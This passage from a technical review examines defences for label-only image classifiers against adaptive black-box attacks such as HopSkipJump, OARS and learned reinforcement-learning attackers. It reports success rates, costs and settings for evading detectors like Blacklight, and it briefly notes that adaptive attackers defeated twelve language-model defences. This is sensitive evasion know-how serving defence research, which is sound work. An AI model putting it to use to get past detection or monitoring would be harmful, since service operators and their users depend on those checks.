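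| Effect of an early mistake | Later rounds can often repair the model | The client already has the label |

The server can estimate its reward because the attack targets a model it owns. If the shared model's accuracy drops, the defence is failing, regardless of who caused the drop. A label-only attack leaves the classifier unchanged, so measuring its accuracy on test pictures can't reveal that somebody is copying it or identifying people in its training data. In the federated tests, policies performed badly without online adaptation, which would usually be unavailable to a label service.

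The assumption behind the convergence proof also fails. If a label service gave everyone false answers, the attacker would lose, but so would the operator, because its benign users would also get wrong labels. The game-based training might still work well in practice, but the proof would not cover it.

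## Tests in which attacker and defender both learn

A test of a defence shows only how well it stops the attacks in the test. Suppose a detector cuts one attack's success rate from 90% to 0% and another's from 60% to 50%. A test with the first attack alone makes the detector look perfect, but someone who tries both will still succeed half the time. A measured success rate is therefore a minimum for what an attacker could achieve, because another method, or better settings for the same one, might succeed more often.

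The same problem affects defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) studied 12 such defences and found that adaptive attackers could get past them, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

### Detectors against attackers that adapt

Blacklight, which matches each query against earlier ones, stopped every attack in its developers' tests, including those that altered each picture at random to avoid a match. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, found that these random changes were a weak adaptation because they also spoiled the attacker's own measurements. They built a stronger one, OARS, which adjusts an existing attack according to which queries the service refuses.

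They tried four label-only attacks on 100 pictures from each dataset, with up to 100,000 queries per picture. Without OARS, Blacklight stopped all four every time. The success rates with OARS were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump (targeted) | 82% | 50% |
| QEBA, a variant of HopSkipJump (targeted) | 98% | 50% |
| SurFree, a search without gradient estimates | 81% | 93% |
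| Boundary Attack | 98% | 38% |

Blacklight still made some attacks slower. On ImageNet, successful HopSkipJump attacks took about 28,000 queries on average. But Feng and colleagues estimated the extra cost at around $18 in that case, the highest they found, and at less than a dollar in many others.

Adjusting the detector did not stop the attacks. As in the trade-off that Hooda and colleagues analysed, a stricter threshold raised Blacklight's false-alarm rate, from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small pictures. Every attack that Feng and colleagues tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Adding a second similarity detector, PIHA, left the four label-only attacks with success rates of 63% to 91%. Against the older detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner, which cancels accounts, all four succeeded on every picture and needed an average of 3 to 21 accounts.

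Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether detectors can withstand adaptive attackers. Liu and colleagues modified DPAttack to get past Blacklight. In attacks on a vision transformer, Blacklight detected the original DPAttack on about 77% of pictures but never detected the modified version, which succeeded on 43% of pictures within 100 queries. Lee and colleagues report that their new detector held the success rate of OARS versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack to 0% over 50,000 queries.

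Both results could be right, since they concern different detectors. Lee and colleagues also found that OARS could get past Blacklight on ImageNet, with success rates of 35% and 55% for the two attacks.

However, Lee and colleagues' evidence for the new detector is limited. They used 20 images from each dataset, and an attack with a true success rate of 14% would fail on all 20 about one time in 20. Their attackers may also have been weak. In their tests, OARS had a 0% success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, whereas Feng and colleagues had reached 82% and 98% with the same two attacks. Even with no defence, Lee and colleagues' attacks needed at least 20,000 queries.

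The test also covered only the part of the detector that groups similar queries. It included no attacker who adapts to the other part, which looks for drifting scores, and no attack as short as the modified DPAttack. That attack averaged about 40 queries when it succeeded, so it might finish before the detector identified it.

### A learning attacker against random noise

An attacker can also use reinforcement learning to learn which changes fool a classifier. Bakos, Madani and Davoudi (2024), in *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword*, trained such an attacker against three classifiers of traffic signs. It changed one pixel at a time, up to 32 of the 1,024 in each picture. It earned 10 points for causing a wrong label, lost 10 for failing, and lost 1 for each change.

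They compared four kinds of answer: the label alone, the label with its score, the label with every score, and a noisy version that gave the true score for the predicted label and random scores for the others. All four gave the label that the classifier had actually predicted.

After about a day of training, the kind of answer the classifier gave made little difference. For each classifier, the four conditions ended within one or two percentage points of one another. Extra information helped the attacker and noise slowed it down, but only early in training. The attacker's average success rate over all of its training was about 74% against ResNet-18, 83% against DenseNet-121 and 73% against MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones.

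Noise seemed to help the attacker in a few classes. The attacker did best with noise, by at least one point, in four of the 43 classes for MobileNetV2, two for ResNet-18 and one for DenseNet-121. For one type of sign, the success rate against MobileNetV2 was up to 30 points higher with noise than with labels alone. Bakos and colleagues suggest that the noise acted as extra training for the attacker. But they used a single random seed, and with so many classes, some large differences could be due to chance.

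The averages are more convincing, and suggest that hiding or scrambling the scores gives little lasting protection against an attacker who can keep practising. The study provides less evidence about misdirection, because the defence never falsified a label.

### The argument for an adaptive defence

In the 2025 version of *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues let both the attacker and the defender learn. As in the defence proposed by Ye, Zhu, Gao and Zhou, a learned policy decides when to return a false label. But Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning rather than meta-reinforcement learning. Each policy trains against particular opponents, and the training does not prepare it to adjust quickly to a new one.

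They begin with a mathematical argument that a frozen classifier cannot stop HopSkipJump if it always answers truthfully, because the search will then converge and find an adversarial example within the allowed size of change. To prevent this, the service must sometimes refuse to answer or return a false label.

The conclusion is too strong, because convergence does not guarantee that the result is close to the original picture. In the earlier two-pixel example, the nearest point on the decision boundary was 2.83 units away. With a distance limit of 2 units, no attack could succeed, even if the classifier returned its actual decision for every query.

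The paper's own results include a similar case, in which HopSkipJump succeeded 30% of the time after 5,000 queries against an adversarially trained MNIST classifier that answered truthfully. Its changes to the pictures averaged 3.41 units, above the limit of 3. More queries might have helped the attack, since the researchers found that the changes kept shrinking beyond 5,000. But the result shows that a truthful classifier can offer real protection if its boundary is far enough from the pictures.

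Another part of the argument is that the defence needs a memory. An attacker and a benign user might send exactly the same picture, and a rule based only on the picture must treat them alike. This rules out a perfect defence without a memory, but a defence that needs none, such as input noise, can still be useful.

### What false labels do to HopSkipJump

The next step is to show that false labels make an unmodified attack worse. The proof concerns HopSkipJump's estimate of the boundary's direction and assumes that every flagged query comes back as "not adversarial". If the defence flags a share η of the queries, whichever side of the boundary they are on, the average estimate shrinks to

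1 − η

times its normal length. When the defence flags everything, only random noise remains and the search stalls.

However, the paper also describes the false label as the classifier's second choice, which can have a different effect. Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a cat to be labelled "dog". Near the boundary between these classes, the second choice turns "dog" into "cat", but it also turns "cat" into "dog". The average estimate is then multiplied by

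1 − 2η

| Share of queries flagged | Flagged queries always "not adversarial" | Flagged queries get the second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | −0.8 |

A negative number means the estimate points the wrong way. This can do more damage to an unsuspecting attacker, but the second choice might also be the label the attacker wants. Feng and colleagues warn of a similar problem with random labels, because a client could get a wrong label just by sending the same unaltered picture twice.

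### Can an attacker always learn a fixed defence?

If the defence follows a fixed rule, an attacker can treat it as part of the environment and use reinforcement learning to find a better way to attack. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues set this out with a reward that counts the queries the defence does not flag:

r = (1 − α₁) + (1 − α₂) + … + (1 − α_T)

Here α is 1 if a query is flagged and 0 otherwise, and T is the number of queries. The attacker repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that increases the expected reward.

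To calculate this reward, the attacker must know which queries the defence flagged. The attacker can tell this from a refusal, but a false label is meant to hide it. The reward also doesn't measure progress towards an adversarial example, so a client who sends only unrelated photographs could get a perfect score without ever finding one. The theorem therefore does not establish the paper's claim that attackers will inevitably defeat a fixed defence.

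The defender can also adapt, by training against the best attacker found so far and earning a reward for every hostile query it flags. If this is the only reward, the defender can maximise it by flagging everyone. Training against one attacker also produces a defence suited to that attacker, who can then adapt again. The researchers acknowledge that the usual guarantees of convergence do not hold when both sides learn at once.

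Their experiments used more sensible rewards. They rewarded the attacker mostly for reducing the change to the picture, and the defender's reward also depended on how it treated benign users. The case for adaptive defences therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

### A radius around the last suspect

Like the detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner, the defence uses a neural network that gives similar codes to a picture and an altered copy of it. It keeps a list of suspected queries from all clients. For each new query, the policy chooses a radius between 0 and 1 around the code of the most recent query on the list. If the new code falls within that radius, the service returns a false label and adds the query to the list. Otherwise it returns the classifier's actual label.

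Suppose codes have two numbers, the last suspect's code is (0.30, 0.40) and the policy chooses a radius of 0.2. A new query with the code (0.36, 0.48) is 0.1 away, so it gets a false label. A query with the code (0.90, 0.10) is about 0.67 away, so it gets a true label.

The policy chooses the radius by comparing the new query with the 25 most recent suspects. A second network, trained on HopSkipJump and benign queries, summarizes the differences in 64 numbers. The researchers first tried hand-designed descriptions of the situation, based on distances, the classifier's scores and their knowledge of how HopSkipJump works, but the policy did not learn well from any of them.

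One version of the training reward for a hostile query was the radius minus the query's distance from the last suspect. For a benign query, it was 1 minus the radius if the service answered correctly and −1 if it did not. This encourages a wide radius during an attack and a narrow one at other times.

The attacker's policy controlled three of HopSkipJump's settings. In later tests, it could also transform pictures before sending them.

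### What happened when they played

The researchers trained the attacker and defender in stages. They usually froze the best opponent found so far and trained the other side against it, and at the end they let both learn at once. The classifier was a ResNet-20 trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. They tested every combination on the same 100 targeted attacks, each with 5,000 queries. An attack counted as a success if it changed the picture by no more than 3 units of Euclidean distance.

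| HopSkipJump attacker | Defence | Success rate | Average change | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | None | 100% | 0.4 | 91.7% |
| Learning | None | 100% | 0.4 | 91.7% |
| Unmodified | Fixed radius | 7% | 10.3 | 91.7% |
| Learning | Fixed radius | 85% | 2.1 | 91.7% |
| Unmodified | Learning | 0% | 15.6 | 91.5% |
| Learning | Trained, then frozen | 2% | 10.7 | 91.5% |
| Trained, then frozen | Learning | 0% | 15.7 | 91.6% |
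| Learning | Learning (best for attacker) | 23% | 7.6 | 91.6% |
| Learning | Learning (best for defender) | 1% | 13.1 | 91.4% |

Against the fixed radius, the attack's success rate rose from 7% to 85% once the attacker learned. This is strong evidence that a test with an unmodified attack can be misleading.

The evidence that a defence must keep learning is weaker. The policy, frozen after training, held a learning attacker to 2%, which is better than the worst result when both sides were learning. It could still choose a different radius for each query, but by a fixed rule. Good training seems to have mattered more than continued adaptation in this case. That would be encouraging for a label service, which has no reliable rewards to learn from after deployment.

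Frozen policies did less well in other tests. On MNIST, a learning HopSkipJump attacker succeeded against a frozen policy 36% of the time. On CIFAR-10, BAGS succeeded 30% of the time. BAGS is a variant of the Boundary Attack that makes better guesses about which changes to try.

An attack's settings can also matter a great deal. With its default settings, BAGS succeeded on only 5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures even without a defence, but after learning it succeeded on all of them. Against the fixed radius, learning raised its success rate from 0% to 93%. A developer who tested a defence only against the default version might have thought the defence worked well when the attack was just badly tuned.

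The 1% and 23% reported when both sides learned HopSkipJump are the best results for each side under the same set-up. The researchers tried up to 30 combinations of training settings and rewards per scenario. The paper gives no average, so the typical result could be anywhere between the two figures. With 100 attacks, the 23% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

Adversarial training added little protection on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump still succeeded every time when there was no other defence, and 86% of the time when it learned to attack the fixed radius. GuidedRay rarely succeeded against adversarially trained networks, probably in large part because it had a tighter limit on how far it could move a picture. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by GuidedRay's maximum of 0.03 moves it only about 1.7 units, whereas the limit here was 3.

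### Facing an unfamiliar opponent

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also tested Blacklight on the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier. HopSkipJump succeeded 15% of the time without modification, 50% with OARS and 78% when it learned by reinforcement learning.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to OARS, which relies on refusals. The researchers replaced Blacklight's refusals with answers that meant "not adversarial", and allowed 5,000 queries, plus 200 for OARS to adjust, instead of 100,000. These changes may explain why OARS did worse than the 82% Feng and colleagues reported. The learned attacker also had an advantage because it was trained for this set-up.

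The most important result for meta-reinforcement learning comes from the researchers' test of their own defence against OARS. On CIFAR-10, a defence trained against their HopSkipJump attacker let OARS succeed 50% of the time, no better than Blacklight. Retraining against OARS cut the success rate to 5%. The paper says that the defence can fully withstand OARS. It did so on MNIST even without retraining, but on CIFAR-10 it came close only after retraining.

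Meta-reinforcement learning might reduce the need for such retraining. The 45-point difference shows the possible gain, but the paper does not test whether a meta-learned policy would achieve it. The retrained defence had many simulated OARS attacks to learn from and a reward that identified the hostile queries, neither of which a policy on a live service would have.

### Conditions that favoured the defence

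In the main tests, half of all queries came from an attacker. The researchers also took two of their CIFAR-10 defences against HopSkipJump and, without retraining them, ran them on benign queries only. Clean accuracy fell from 91.7% for the classifier alone to 90.5% and 90.9%. On a service with a million benign queries a day, that would mean about 8,000 to 12,000 extra wrong answers.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suggest retraining the defence when the share of hostile queries changes, which would first require the operator to know that share.

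The benign queries were also easier to recognize as benign than some real ones would be. The researchers added random noise to them so that noise alone would not give an attacker away, but they sampled each picture independently. Consecutive pictures from a security camera are similar, so if the defence flagged one as suspicious, the next would probably fall inside the radius.

The tests ran only one attack at a time. If two attackers took turns, the last suspect would often belong to the other attack, and its code might be far from the new query's code. The policy could widen the radius, but that would catch more benign users. The researchers expect they could extend the list of suspects to handle several attacks, but did not test this.

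The pictures were at most 32 by 32 pixels, and the attacks used far more queries than DPAttack's 20 or so. The defence took about 8 milliseconds to answer a CIFAR-10 query on an ordinary desktop processor, so speed may not be a serious obstacle, but larger pictures could be harder to compare reliably.

The paper lists 5,000 to 50,000 queries for training an attacker's HopSkipJump policy, in addition to the 5,000 in each test attack. The training queries would cost $5 to $50 at Amazon's price, and the attacker could reuse the trained policy on new pictures. All of these attackers were looking for adversarial examples, so the experiments did not cover model stealing, membership inference or model inversion, three of the four attacks that Ye, Zhu, Gao and Zhou's defence is supposed to stop.
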